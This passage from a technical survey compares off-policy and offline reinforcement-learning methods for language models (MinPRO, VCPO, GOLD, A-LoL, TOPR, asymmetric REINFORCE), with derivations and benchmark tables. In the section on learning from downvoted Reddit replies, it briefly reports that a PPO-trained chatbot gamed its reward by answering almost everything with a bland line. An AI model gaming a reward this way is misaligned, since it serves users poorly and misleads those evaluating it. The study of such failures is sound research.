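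In the example, A and B share a first token, which the reference policy picks with probability 0.8 and the optimal policy with probability 0.53, a ratio of 0.66. After that token, the probability of continuing to A rises from 0.625 to 0.82, a ratio of 1.31. Token-level weighting therefore wrongly gives A's second token a weight of 1.31, even though the optimal policy writes A less often than the reference policy does and the correct weight for the whole response is 0.87.

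In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026) derive that a token's weight should be the product of the ratios up to and including that token, $\rho_{1:t}=\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_t$. Later ratios drop out because the derivation uses the token's advantage under the current policy, which already averages over the continuations that policy might generate. In practice, they give each token the advantage of a finished response, whose ending comes from the old policy. Making that exact would require the later ratios as well, which gives the whole-response weight again. Without a KL term, only whole-response weights lead to the right optimum, as the section on regression explains.

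The prefix product explodes too, only later in the response. Lei and colleagues' method, MinPRO, replaces the product over earlier tokens with the smallest of their ratios:

$$\text{weight of token } t=\mathrm{clip}\left(\rho_t\cdot\min_{i<t}\rho_i,\;0,\;5\right)$$

A token counts for less if the current policy would have been very unlikely to write some earlier token in the response. GSPO clips the geometric mean of a response's token ratios, and M2PO drops tokens with extreme ratios until the spread of the rest falls below a limit. Qwen3 base models were trained on 17,000 mathematics questions, with each batch of responses held in a buffer before use. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. Before this training, the model scores 26.3.

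| Age of responses, in updates | GRPO | GSPO | CISPO | M2PO | MinPRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 57.8 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 59.3 |
| 32–47 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 59.4 |
| 64–79 | 47.0 | 48.2 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 58.3 |
| 128–143 | – | – | – | – | 57.3 |
| 256–271 | – | – | – | – | 57.2 |

On stale data, CISPO scored about ten points higher than GRPO. CISPO keeps the tokens it caps, while GRPO drops the tokens it clips, but the two methods also use different bounds. CISPO and MinPRO share bounds, so the prefix factor accounts for the difference between their scores, which was 2.6 points at 32–47 updates and 1.7 at 64–79. At 14 billion parameters and 32–47 updates, MinPRO scored 62.6, CISPO 61.7 and GRPO 51.6.

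These scores make the unstable methods look better than they are, because Lei and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, chosen on the same benchmarks. CISPO's training reward, for example, collapsed in runs where its best checkpoint still scored well. On a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, MinPRO again had the steadiest reward curve.

The results support MinPRO better than they support the theory behind it. At 64–79 updates, Lei and colleagues tried the cumulative product from the derivation, clipped at the same bounds. It scored 52.7, below CISPO, which ignores the prefix. The geometric mean of the prefix ratios scored 57.3, only a point below MinPRO, which uses the minimum ratio.

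The minimum is also a poor estimate of the product. It never rises along a response and is nearly always below 1, so MinPRO lowers the weights of later tokens even when the prefix has become more likely under the current policy, which should raise them. In the normal model, the minimum is about 0.85 after ten tokens and 0.72 after a thousand. Much of MinPRO's benefit may therefore come from taking smaller steps on the later parts of long responses.

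The geometric mean in GSPO has a different bias. Taking the $T$-th root of a whole-response weight removes nearly all of the variation. At 1,000 tokens, a weight of 148 becomes 1.005 and a weight of 0.007 becomes 0.995. GSPO therefore needs narrow bounds, which Lei and colleagues set at 0.002 on either side of 1. The resulting weight works more as a test of whether a response has drifted too far than as a correction for the amount of drift.

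Per-token weights alone do not always keep training stable in larger models. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) compares methods that all use importance weights, on models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, with new responses generated only every 64 updates. At 8 and 32 billion parameters, both plain importance-weighted training and CISPO learned well at first and then lost much of their accuracy. Combining per-token weights with a proximal KL penalty preserved the gains at all four model sizes.

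### Treating some tokens as if they were fresh

*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts rejection sampling, a way of drawing from one distribution using samples from another. At each position, the method finds the largest ratio $M$ of current to old probability over the possible tokens. It accepts the logged token with probability $\rho_t/M$. An accepted token gets a weight of 1, and a rejected one keeps its ratio $\rho_t$.

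Accepted tokens do follow the current policy's distribution, given the prefix. Li and colleagues conclude that setting their weight to 1 introduces no bias. That would be true if the method discarded the rejected tokens, but it keeps them, and the average weight of a token comes to

$$\frac{\rho_t}{M}\cdot 1+\left(1-\frac{\rho_t}{M}\right)\rho_t=\rho_t+\frac{\rho_t(1-\rho_t)}{M}$$

With $M=2$, a token with a ratio of 0.5 gets an average weight of 0.625, and a token with a ratio of 2 always gets a weight of 1. The method pulls every weight towards 1, so it is a smooth form of clipping that introduces its own bias. The prefix still comes from the old policy.

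The acceptance test works well as a form of clipping. On four mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-8B-Base, adding it raised GRPO's average score from 49.1 to 52.6. It raised the average of DAPO, a version of GRPO with a higher upper bound, from 51.2 to 55.1. CISPO scored 54.4 in the same comparison. On the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the gains were 6.4 and 4.8 points. When Li and colleagues reused each batch for 4, 8 or 16 updates, every method's accuracy fell with reuse, but the versions with the acceptance test remained more accurate than those without it.

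In the same experiments, a control version of GRPO with all weights set to 1, which means no correction for staleness, averaged 47.3. Unclipped token ratios raised the average to 48.1 and clipped ones to 49.1, so standard importance weighting added less than two points in that setting.

The acceptance test adds only about 1% to the training time, but it needs the old policy's probabilities for the most likely alternatives at each position (Li and colleagues use the top 10 to 50) as well as for the token that policy chose. A system has to save these probabilities when it generates the response.

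### Letting the effective sample size set the step

When a batch of 512 responses has an effective sample size of only five, one option is to take a smaller step instead of changing the weights. VCPO, a method from Huang and colleagues, divides the effective sample size by the batch size, compares the result with its value on fresh data, and multiplies the learning rate by the square root of that ratio. If the ratio falls to 1%, the learning rate falls to a tenth of its base value. VCPO still caps whole-response weights at 8, but it computes the effective sample size from the uncapped weights.

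VCPO also changes the baseline. The usual baseline is the average reward, but the responses that contribute most to the variance are those with large weights and large gradients. Huang and colleagues show that the constant with the lowest variance is

$$b=\frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2\,r_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2},\qquad g_i=\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i|x_i)$$

Computing the gradient norms adds 19% to the time of each step.

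| Task (Qwen2.5-7B) | Maximum age, in updates | Accuracy, VCPO | Accuracy, fresh samples | GPU hours, VCPO / fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown puzzles | 10 | 41.9% | 38.4% | 90 / 143 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 71.6% | 72.0% | 93 / 134 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 27.8% | 26.7% | 169 / 420 |

Training remained stable with responses up to 128 updates old. On grade-school problems with Qwen2-1.5B and a lag of 12, truncation, masking and M2PO all collapsed. A run with truncation and a small KL penalty towards the reference policy also collapsed, and it reached a lower peak. Huang and colleagues deliberately ran this test on older graphics cards whose rounding errors can cause collapse even without lag, so staleness is not the only possible cause. A fixed learning rate ten times lower stabilised training on MATH, but the policy learned more slowly and ended up less accurate.

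M2PO's failure here conflicts with Lei and colleagues' results, where it nearly matched MinPRO on much older data. Huang and colleagues suspect the mix of data ages is responsible. Their queue contains responses from several versions of the policy, whereas M2PO was designed for data that are all equally old.

In *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026) instead compute the effective sample size from token ratios, as a share $e$ between 0 and 1. Their method, P3O, caps each token's weight at $e$ and adds a penalty with coefficient $1-e$ for moving away from the behaviour policy. The two groups' measures can differ greatly. In the normal model at 1,000 tokens, the whole-response share is 0.005%, while the token-level share is 99%, so P3O would set the cap at 0.99 and the penalty coefficient at only 0.01.

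P3O's results are mixed, and each comes from a single run. When the system generated responses at 8-bit precision and trained at 16-bit, GRPO on Qwen3-8B-Base collapsed to 3% on a set of AMC competition problems by iteration 30, while P3O reached 53%. On grade-school problems, with responses from model versions up to ten behind the current one, GRPO led in the middle of training, but P3O finished with a reward of 0.61 to GRPO's 0.51. In a test with a long answer budget, GRPO with a wide clip beat P3O on all five benchmarks.

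### What carries over to a fixed log

All of these 2026 experiments use old samples but keep refreshing them. Even at a delay of 271 updates, the next batch comes from a newer and usually better policy, so the gap between the current policy and its data stays limited. With a fixed log, the gap can grow for as long as training continues. Staleness can also slow learning before training collapses. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B learned more slowly as they allowed older responses, with the clearest delay when responses could be up to eight updates old. Their remedy is to discard some of the stalest responses and train on newer ones, which an offline method cannot do.

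The variance calculation also applies to a fixed log, as does the difference between capping a weight and removing a gradient. Scaling the learning rate works there too, but it would slow training more and more as the policy moved away from the data.

The larger obstacle is that the denominator may be unknown. Every method above divides by probabilities that the generating system recorded, but a log of human answers or of responses from a discontinued model may not include any. A model fitted to the log can supply substitutes, as can the reference policy, which A-LoL uses in the ratio that it clips. Either will be somewhat wrong. If the substitute is off by 0.01 in the log-probability of every token, always in the same direction, the weight of a 1,000-token response is off by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, while each token ratio is off by only about 1%. When the behaviour policy is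 unknown, this smaller error is a stronger reason to use token-level ratios than their low variance is.

Recorded probabilities can also be wrong. Fakoor and colleagues sampled responses at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.2, but their system recorded each token's probability before applying the temperature. The ratios therefore did not account for the temperature's effect on sampling. At 0.6, both GRPO and P3O collapsed.

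The effective sample size cannot reliably detect errors in the recorded probabilities, because it measures only how much the ratios vary. If every recorded probability were twice the true one, all the token ratios would be half their correct size, but their effective sample size would not change.

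## Two offline policy-gradient methods: GOLD and A-LoL

Importance weights have the behaviour policy's probabilities in the denominator, but a fixed log often lacks them. GOLD (generation by off-policy learning from demonstrations) replaces them with a constant. A-LoL (advantage-leftover lunch) uses the probabilities of a reference policy trained to imitate the log. Both methods then keep the weights within fixed bounds and train only on responses with positive weights, except for one variant of A-LoL that became unstable.

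### How GOLD works

*Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (Pang and He, 2020) starts from a log of good demonstrations, such as news articles with human summaries or German sentences with English translations. The log contains no scores, and nobody knows how likely the writers were to choose each word. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the model to give some probability to every demonstration, including the odd ones. Pang and He wanted a model whose outputs are reliably good, even if it can't reproduce every human answer.

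Their derivation begins with the product of the token ratios up to the current token. In practice this product was sensitive to the training settings and slow to converge, so they kept only the current token's ratio. For the denominator, they treat all $N$ demonstrations as equally likely, which gives the constant $1/N$. A constant only rescales the gradient, so they drop it:

$$\nabla J\approx\sum_{\text{demonstrations}}\;\sum_t \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$$

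Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, $a_t$ is the next token of the demonstration, and $\hat Q$ is the total reward from that token onwards. Each token's weight is now its own probability under the model, so it can't exceed 1.

The three versions of GOLD differ in how they assign rewards. GOLD-δ, the simplest, gives every demonstration a reward of 1. GOLD-p and GOLD-s first fine-tune a model in the ordinary way, freeze it, and use its probability for each token as a measure of how typical that token is. GOLD-p adds up the log-probabilities, so a single very unlikely token can make the total very low. GOLD-s adds up the probabilities themselves, so an unlikely token lowers the total by at most 1.

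Several further adjustments keep the gradient steady:

| Source of variance or instability | Remedy in GOLD | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios multiplied over many tokens | Use only the current token's ratio | The weight ignores how likely the prefix is |
| Unknown behaviour probabilities | Put a constant in the denominator | Common wordings crowd out rarer ones |
| Weights that change with every update | Compute them from a copy of the policy, refreshed every 1,000 to 5,000 steps | The weights are slightly out of date |
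| Weights that differ by orders of magnitude | Set a lower bound of 0.1 to 0.2 | Training still fits some noise |
| Rewards summed over a long continuation | Stop after five more tokens and subtract a constant baseline | A token gets no credit for later effects |
| Negative returns on demonstrations | Set a lower bound on the probabilities used in the reward | Rare and very rare tokens count the same |

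The copy of the policy interrupts a feedback loop in which a token's rising probability immediately raises its weight, which raises its probability further. The five-token limit had little effect on performance, as Pang and He found similar results with windows of five, seven or ten future tokens and slightly worse results with three or fewer.

The baseline and the lower bound on each token's probability also affect how much the reward matters. In the transformer experiments, GOLD-p uses a baseline of −60 and a lower bound of 0.01, so the return over six tokens lies between about 32 and 60, and the best continuation gets less than twice the weight of the worst. GOLD-s uses a baseline of 0 and a lower bound of 0.1, which allows a tenfold difference.

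### The constant changes the target

A true importance weight equals 1 whenever the policy matches the people who wrote the demonstrations, and training then leaves the policy unchanged. GOLD's weight does not keep the policy at that match. Suppose that, after some prefix, 60% of writers choose one word and 40% another, with equal returns. Ordinary fine-tuning learns those proportions. GOLD without a lower bound on the weight moves all the probability to the more common word, because it maximises the expected probability of the writers' choice, not its logarithm. With a lower bound of 0.1, the rarer word keeps about 7%.

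Pang and He wanted this sharpening, and their results show it. On a task of writing questions about a passage, GOLD-s raised the BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a human answer, from 14.23 to 16.10. GOLD-δ reached 14.96, so the likelihood-based reward accounts for part of the gain. Perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to the text it is tested on, rose from 29 to 158 on unseen human questions because GOLD gave little probability to the less predictable words.

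The gains were smaller with transformers. With BART, a pretrained model of about 400 million parameters, BLEU on the same task rose from 20.68 to 21.98. Human judges preferred GOLD's questions in 38% of comparisons and those from ordinary fine-tuning in 28.5%, with the rest tied. GOLD also scored higher on two summarisation tasks.

GOLD-s has a more peaked output distribution than an ordinary fine-tuned model, and the quality of its outputs depends less on how they are sampled. When Pang and He sampled from the 20 most likely words at each step instead of always taking the most likely one, the ordinary model's BLEU score fell from 14.13 to 10.08, while GOLD-s's fell only from 16.06 to 15.38.

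Human ratings of GOLD's questions also stayed stable as the questions got longer, while ratings of the ordinary model's questions fell beyond 14 words. This may be because a sharper model makes fewer unusual choices that could lead to later errors. Pang and He attribute it to GOLD training on prefixes from the model's own distribution, which is less likely because every training prefix comes from a human text and they dropped the product of ratios that would have corrected for this.

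### Later uses of GOLD's weighting

AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming competitions, used a milder version of GOLD. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) gives each token a reward of 1 and the weight $\max(\sqrt{p},\,0.05)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. A token with a probability of 1% gets a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.01. Sharpening suits this task because the log contains many solutions to each problem and the system needs only one that works. Adding GOLD raised the share of problems solved from 10.6% to 12.4% for a billion-parameter model that drew 1,000 samples per problem and submitted ten. With a million samples, the share rose from 23.2% to 24.2%, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

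Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reintroduced the same weighting as Dynamic Fine-Tuning in *On the Generalization of SFT*. They cite GOLD and object to its $1/N$ assumption, but their loss is GOLD-δ without the lower bound or the periodically refreshed copy. They trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.9 on average before training, 18.0 after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6 with the probability weights. LLaMA-3.2-3B scored only 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.7 with the weights.

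Wu and colleagues also built an offline reinforcement learning log by sampling four answers per question from the 1.5-billion-parameter model and keeping the correct ones. Plain fine-tuning on this log scored 24.0, probability weighting 35.4 and the online method GRPO 32.0. All these scores come from answers sampled at temperature 1.0, which favours sharper models. Lowering the temperature might have given the other methods some of the same gain without retraining, but the comparison doesn't test this.

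Weighting by the model's own probabilities works badly for teaching it new facts, because these start with low probabilities and so get low weights. On factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while probability weighting lowered it to 30.1%.

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports the same problem on medical questions and traces it to drift from the starting model. Training on 10,000 examples with probability weights lowered LLaMA-2-7B's average accuracy from 31.4% to 29.2%. Adding a small KL penalty towards the starting model raised it to 42.0%. The same penalty added to ordinary fine-tuning gave only 31.0%, so the benefit came from the combination. With 100,000 examples, probability weighting without the penalty reached 38.1%, compared with 35.7% for ordinary fine-tuning.

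*PriFT* (2026) lists several successors, some of which also use the model's uncertainty about the next token. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out that probability alone hardly distinguishes a difficult reasoning step from a noisy token.

### How A-LoL works

GOLD learns from demonstrations that it assumes to be good. Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, designed A-LoL for logs of mixed quality, where a classifier or reward model can score each response. The method treats the whole response as one action, so any score for a finished text can serve as the reward, including a sum of several scores. It has five steps:

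1. Fine-tune a model on the logged responses and freeze it as the reference policy.
2. Add a *value head*, a small network on top of the frozen model that predicts the expected reward for a prompt. Train it on the rewards of responses sampled from the reference policy.
3. Subtract this prediction from the reward of each logged response to get its advantage, and discard every response with a negative advantage.
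4. Draw the remaining responses with probability proportional to their advantage, which Baheti and colleagues call priority sampling.
5. Update the policy with the gradient below.

$$A(x,y)\;\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\right)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$$

As in CISPO, a response still contributes to the gradient when its weight is clipped. With $\epsilon=0.9$, the setting in the main experiment, clipping keeps the weight between 0.1 and 1.9.

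The second step requires a little sampling and a reward function that can score new text. In the main experiment, Baheti and colleagues sampled one response for each of 280 prompts and trained the value head in about ten minutes. Computing advantages for the whole log took four hours.

Steps 4 and 5 both favour responses with high advantages, so a response's weight is proportional to the square of its advantage. In the three-response example, A has an advantage of 0.1, B of −0.9 and C of 1.1. A-LoL discards B, draws each copy of C eleven times as often as each copy of A, and then gives C's gradient eleven times the weight of A's. Although the log holds more copies of A, C receives 98% of the total weight before the importance weight is applied. If C scores highly because of a mistake in the reward model, very little counteracts that mistake.

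Baheti and colleagues tested several of these choices separately. Without the clip, the loss soon became undefined and the model's output degenerated. An $\epsilon$ of 0.2 did slightly worse than 0.9. Priority sampling beat random sampling, and removing responses with negative advantages beat keeping them.

### Four ways to weight a response

Clipping keeps the whole-response weight from exploding, but it replaces most weights with one of two values. Baheti and colleagues found that 66% of the weights were above 1.9 and 23% were below 0.1, so clipping set nearly nine in ten to one of these bounds. Responses at the upper bound get nineteen times the weight of those at the lower bound.

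A second version, confusingly named "A-LoL sequence", clips a separate ratio for each token, though all tokens of a response still share one advantage. Only 24% of these per-token ratios fell outside the clipping bounds.

The reference-free version sets the importance weight to 1, which reduces the method to fine-tuning on the better responses, weighted by advantage. It is a useful control for measuring how much the importance weight adds.

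The KL version also removes the importance weight, and subtracts $\beta\,\nabla\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for each logged response to keep the policy near the reference. Because the reference policy is frozen, this term equals $\beta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, and the total weight on $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ is $A-\beta$. A response with a positive advantage smaller than $\beta$ therefore gets a negative weight, and the loss can fall without limit as that response becomes less likely. A penalty that compares the two models' full next-token distributions at each position, as in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, avoids this problem because it can never be negative.

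In the main experiment, the KL version's validation reward dropped towards the end of training. Baheti and colleagues observed that training had begun to minimise the penalty term instead of improving the reward, which the negative weights would cause. On a separate commonsense task, the KL version degenerated entirely.

### The Helpful and Harmless experiment

The main experiment uses Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset of conversations, each ending in two model responses, one of which a person preferred. Baheti and colleagues started every method from the same fine-tuned LLaMA-7B and ran each with three random seeds on 143,000 conversations. DPO trained on both responses, while the reward-based methods used only the preferred ones, of which A-LoL discarded about 33%. The researchers scored the best checkpoint of each run with a larger reward model than the one used in training.

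| Method | Average reward | Average length | Share of distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.7 | 51.1 | 0.40 |
| Plain likelihood | 51.9 | 43.3 | 0.55 |
| Likelihood weighted by reward | 54.8 | 42.7 | 0.62 |
| A-LoL, reference-free | 56.4 | 40.7 | 0.65 |
| A-LoL | 57.3 | 42.3 | 0.66 |
| A-LoL, per-token weights | 57.6 | 40.1 | 0.73 |
| A-LoL, KL version | 57.9 | 44.0 | 0.64 |
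| DPO | 58.6 | 66.7 | 0.50 |
| PPO | 48.0 | 16.9 | 0.55 |
| Preferred responses in the test set | 50.3 | 46.7 | 0.77 |

Most of A-LoL's gain comes from choosing and weighting the data. Plain likelihood training on the preferred responses adds seven points to the starting model's score, and the reference-free version of A-LoL adds another 4.5. The importance weight adds only about one point more, although the per-token version also makes the responses noticeably more varied. The KL version's score comes from its best checkpoint, so it doesn't reflect that version's drop late in training.

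The discarded responses seem to have been bad. Baheti and colleagues read the 50 with the lowest advantages and judged 26 to be unsafe, even though people had preferred them to the alternative. Both responses in a pair can be poor, and a method that only compares them can't detect this.

They also tested GOLD's probability weighting, multiplied by the reward. It scored 54.5, no better than weighting by reward alone.

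DPO had the highest average reward, but its responses were about 50% longer than the others and often repetitive. In one, the model repeated that it was "a system" until it reached the length limit. Human judges compared each method's responses with the preferred ones in the test set. On safety, A-LoL with per-token weights won 63% of its comparisons and DPO won 54%. On helpfulness, A-LoL with whole-response weights won 54% and DPO won 48%. Both differences could be due to chance, since each method had fewer than 50 safety comparisons and about 130 helpfulness comparisons.

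With GPT-4 as the judge, the differences in favour of A-LoL were larger. On helpfulness, the per-token version won 55% and DPO 41%. However, GPT-4 was told that a good response should not contain repetitive details, and repetition is DPO's main fault here.

The comparison with PPO is little evidence about online training. PPO scored 48.0, below plain likelihood training, which suggests that this PPO run went wrong. It did well on conversations that called for a refusal but badly on requests for help, and its responses were a quarter as long as DPO's. Baheti and colleagues did try four learning rates and ran PPO for six days, about six times as long as the offline methods. But PPO was trained on responses from a weak 7-billion-parameter model, whereas the offline methods were trained on responses from a 52-billion-parameter model. In Hu and colleagues' comparison from the same year, PPO clearly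 beat plain fine-tuning.

### Learning from downvoted replies

Baheti and colleagues also trained DialoGPT, a chatbot with 355 million parameters, once on 88,000 upvoted Reddit replies and once on 87,000 downvoted ones. The reward was the sum of five automatic scores, each between 0 and 1, for fluency, safety, engagement, likely upvotes and variety of words.

| Training | Upvoted replies | Downvoted replies |
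|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood (the reference policy) | 2.93 | 2.87 |
| A-LoL, reference-free | 3.15 | 3.13 |
| A-LoL, per-token weights | 3.28 | 3.18 |
| PPO | 3.06 | 3.06 |

A-LoL discarded 36% of the upvoted replies and 48% of the downvoted ones. A model trained with A-LoL on the remaining downvoted replies scored higher than any model that Baheti and colleagues trained on upvoted replies without using advantages. The model trained with PPO exploited a flaw in the reward by answering almost everything with a bland line such as "I'm not sure what you mean."

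This is weaker evidence of robustness to bad data than it looks, because by the same five scores, plain training on downvoted replies was only 0.06 worse than training on upvoted ones. The five scores were also both the training reward and the test, and no human judges rated the replies. GOLD's weighting again reduced variety, with the share of distinct three-word sequences falling from 0.61 to 0.41 on the upvoted data.

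All of these A-LoL experiments use small or early models, the newest being LLaMA-7B from 2023, so they provide little evidence of how well the method would work on current models.

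## Learning from bad responses without collapse

A-LoL discards every response with a negative advantage, and GOLD assumes that the log contains none. Leaving out bad responses keeps training stable but loses the information in them. A log of attempts at hard problems may hold far more wrong solutions than right ones, and the wrong ones show which mistakes a model tends to make. They are hard to use because training on a fixed log penalises the same bad response on every pass, no matter how unlikely the current policy is to produce it.

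### Why the penalty does not fade

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by the response's advantage. Naive off-policy REINFORCE applies the same update to logged responses without the importance weight.

Consider a policy that chooses among a few responses with a softmax, $\pi(y)=e^{z_y}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, where each response has its own adjustable score, or logit, $z_y$. Raising a logit changes the log-probability of its own response at the rate

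$$\frac{\partial\log\pi(y)}{\partial z_y}=1-\pi(y)$$

The update raises the logit of a good response by an amount that shrinks to zero as the response's probability approaches 1. It lowers the logit of a bad response by an amount that grows as the probability falls, so the update is strongest when the probability is already near zero and lowering it further gains nothing.

In online training this does no harm, because the model rarely samples a response whose probability is near zero. In the three-response example, however, B makes up 30% of the log throughout training. An importance weight restores the online behaviour by multiplying the push by $\pi(y)/0.3$. The table shows the push from each logged copy of B if its advantage is −1.

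| Current probability of B | Push without a weight | Push with an importance weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.097 |
| 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.010 |
| 0.0003 | 0.9997 | 0.001 |

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* that repeated unweighted penalties on a response make its probability fall exponentially. If each penalty lowers the response's logit by about 0.1, a hundred penalties divide its odds by more than 20,000. With importance weighting, the probability falls only about as fast as one over the number of updates.

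A language model applies a softmax at every token, so the same formula holds for each token of a bad response. But the logits share parameters, so lowering the probability of a bad response also affects good text. The freed probability goes mainly to responses the policy already makes likely, which may include other bad responses that aren't in the log.

### TOPR: an importance weight for bad responses only

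A full importance weight solves this problem but brings back the variance of long products. It also makes the policy learn very slowly from good responses it rarely produces, which are the most useful examples for improving it. For instance, a good response with a probability of 0.2 in the log and 0.002 under the current policy gets a weight of only 0.01.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* therefore treats the two kinds of response differently. Its method, TOPR, uses the update

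$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[c(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\right],\qquad c(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } R(y)\ge 0\\[2pt] \min\left(\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)},\,1\right) & \text{if } R(y)<0\end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is the behaviour policy and $R$ is the reward minus any baseline. Good responses get ordinary fine-tuning at full weight. Bad responses get the ratio of current to logged probability, cut off at 1, so the penalty fades as they become rare and no single ratio can explode.

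The objective behind this update has an upper limit only because the ratio can fall to zero. With any floor above zero, it becomes unbounded again. This may be one reason A-LoL, which clips the ratio to at least 0.1, worked better without negative-advantage responses.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and two sets of math problems, GSM8K (grade-school) and MATH (competition). The model wrote 16 solutions to each GSM8K training question and 32 to each MATH training question. A right answer received a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1, with no baseline or KL penalty. The model then trained on these solutions for a single pass.

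On GSM8K, naive REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of its outputs no longer contained a recognisable final answer. PPO made little progress because its clipping soon removed the gradient for most responses. DPO did better but stayed well below TOPR. On MATH, TOPR nearly doubled the share of problems solved in one attempt, compared with the starting model.

The asymmetry and the truncation matter mainly under difficult conditions. Truncating the ratio at 1 for good responses as well gave a slightly higher peak accuracy, but it failed when right answers had little weight in the training data. Untruncated importance weights did as well as TOPR in the default setting, although gradients grew steadily during training. When 60% of the data were wrong answers and the limit on gradient size was 100 instead of 1, the untruncated version ended with 31% invalid solutions,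 up from 12% before training. Under the same conditions, TOPR still improved on the starting model.

In a further test, Llama 3 70B wrote and judged solutions to MATH problems, and a different model, with 8B parameters, trained on 480,000 of these judgements. The 8B model's accuracy at judging solutions rose from 32.6% to 70.9%, and the share of unreadable judgements fell from 34.2% to 0.9%. Weighting votes among 32 solutions by its judgements gave 61.5% accuracy on MATH, compared with 55.5% for a plain majority vote.

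TOPR needs the behaviour policy's probability for every bad response, which a log of human answers can't supply.

### Asymmetric REINFORCE: a lower baseline

A simpler remedy changes only the baseline. In online training, the baseline affects the noise in the gradient but not its average. When training on logged responses without importance weights, the baseline also affects the final policy.

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study the objective

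$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\left(r(x,y)-(\hat V(x)+\delta V)\right)\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

where $\hat V$ is the mean reward of the logged responses to the prompt and $\delta V$ is a constant. They recommend a $\delta V$ of about −0.1, which lowers the baseline. Good responses then get more weight and bad ones less.

Later papers differ on the sign of the baseline's offset from the mean. Cao and colleagues and *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) subtract a positive constant, which agrees with Arnal and colleagues' original. In *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues add $\delta$ to the mean and class the method among those that emphasise failures. If $\delta$ is positive, this is the opposite of what Arnal and colleagues recommend, so results for it don't count against their version.

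The critical value for the baseline is the mean reward, at which the positive and negative advantages in the logged data cancel exactly. Arnal and colleagues prove that, for a softmax with a separate logit for each response, training with any lower baseline produces a policy with a higher expected reward than the behaviour policy. With a baseline at or above the mean, the policy generally ends up producing a single response. Huo and colleagues find the same boundary by comparing the total weight of positive and negative advantages. When the negative total is larger, no stable equilibrium exists.

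When the baseline equals the mean reward, the policy keeps only the response with the largest product of logged frequency and advantage, which may not be the best one. The table applies Arnal and colleagues' formula to the three-response example and to a second log in which the mediocre response A dominates. Both have a mean reward of 0.9.

| Baseline | Final probability of C (log: 50% A, 30% B, 20% C) | Final probability of C (log: 80% A, 15% B, 5% C) |
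|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.316 | 0.079 |
| 0 | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.094 |
| 0.8 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.9 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

A higher baseline gives a better policy with the first log, but with the second, a baseline of 0.8 eliminates the best response, and a new log sampled from that policy would not contain it. A very low baseline avoids this but hardly improves on copying the log.

Arnal and colleagues first tested this on an artificial problem with 100 possible actions and a mean reward of about 0.54. As soon as the baseline reached the mean, the final policy chose only one action. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH, with eight solutions per problem and rewards of +1 and −1. They tried values of $\delta V$ from −0.5 to 0.3 and replaced the behaviour policy with the current one every 250 steps.

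With Llama, training accuracy rose as $\delta V$ approached zero from below, and test accuracy also rose, but less strongly. Both collapsed when $\delta V$ was zero or higher, and collapsed sooner at larger values. In a separate comparison, all seven runs with $\delta V=0$ collapsed, while runs at −0.1 were more stable. The results with Qwen were similar.

Cao and colleagues show that lowering the baseline by $\delta$ is the same as adding ordinary fine-tuning on the whole log, including the failures, with weight $\delta$. This is a form of pessimism, but it also weakly trains the model to imitate wrong answers. For example, if all eight solutions to a problem are wrong and $\delta = 0.1$, each has an advantage of zero under the mean baseline and +0.1 under the lowered one.

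Lowering the baseline also doesn't remove the runaway logits. In the first log of the table, a baseline of 0.5 still leaves B with a negative weight. The policy's probabilities converge, but the logit of B keeps falling. This can be harmless in a lookup table but may cause problems in a neural network. Refreshing the data every 250 steps probably helped, because responses the policy had stopped producing dropped out of the training set. They would stay in a fixed log, so −0.1 may not be enough there.

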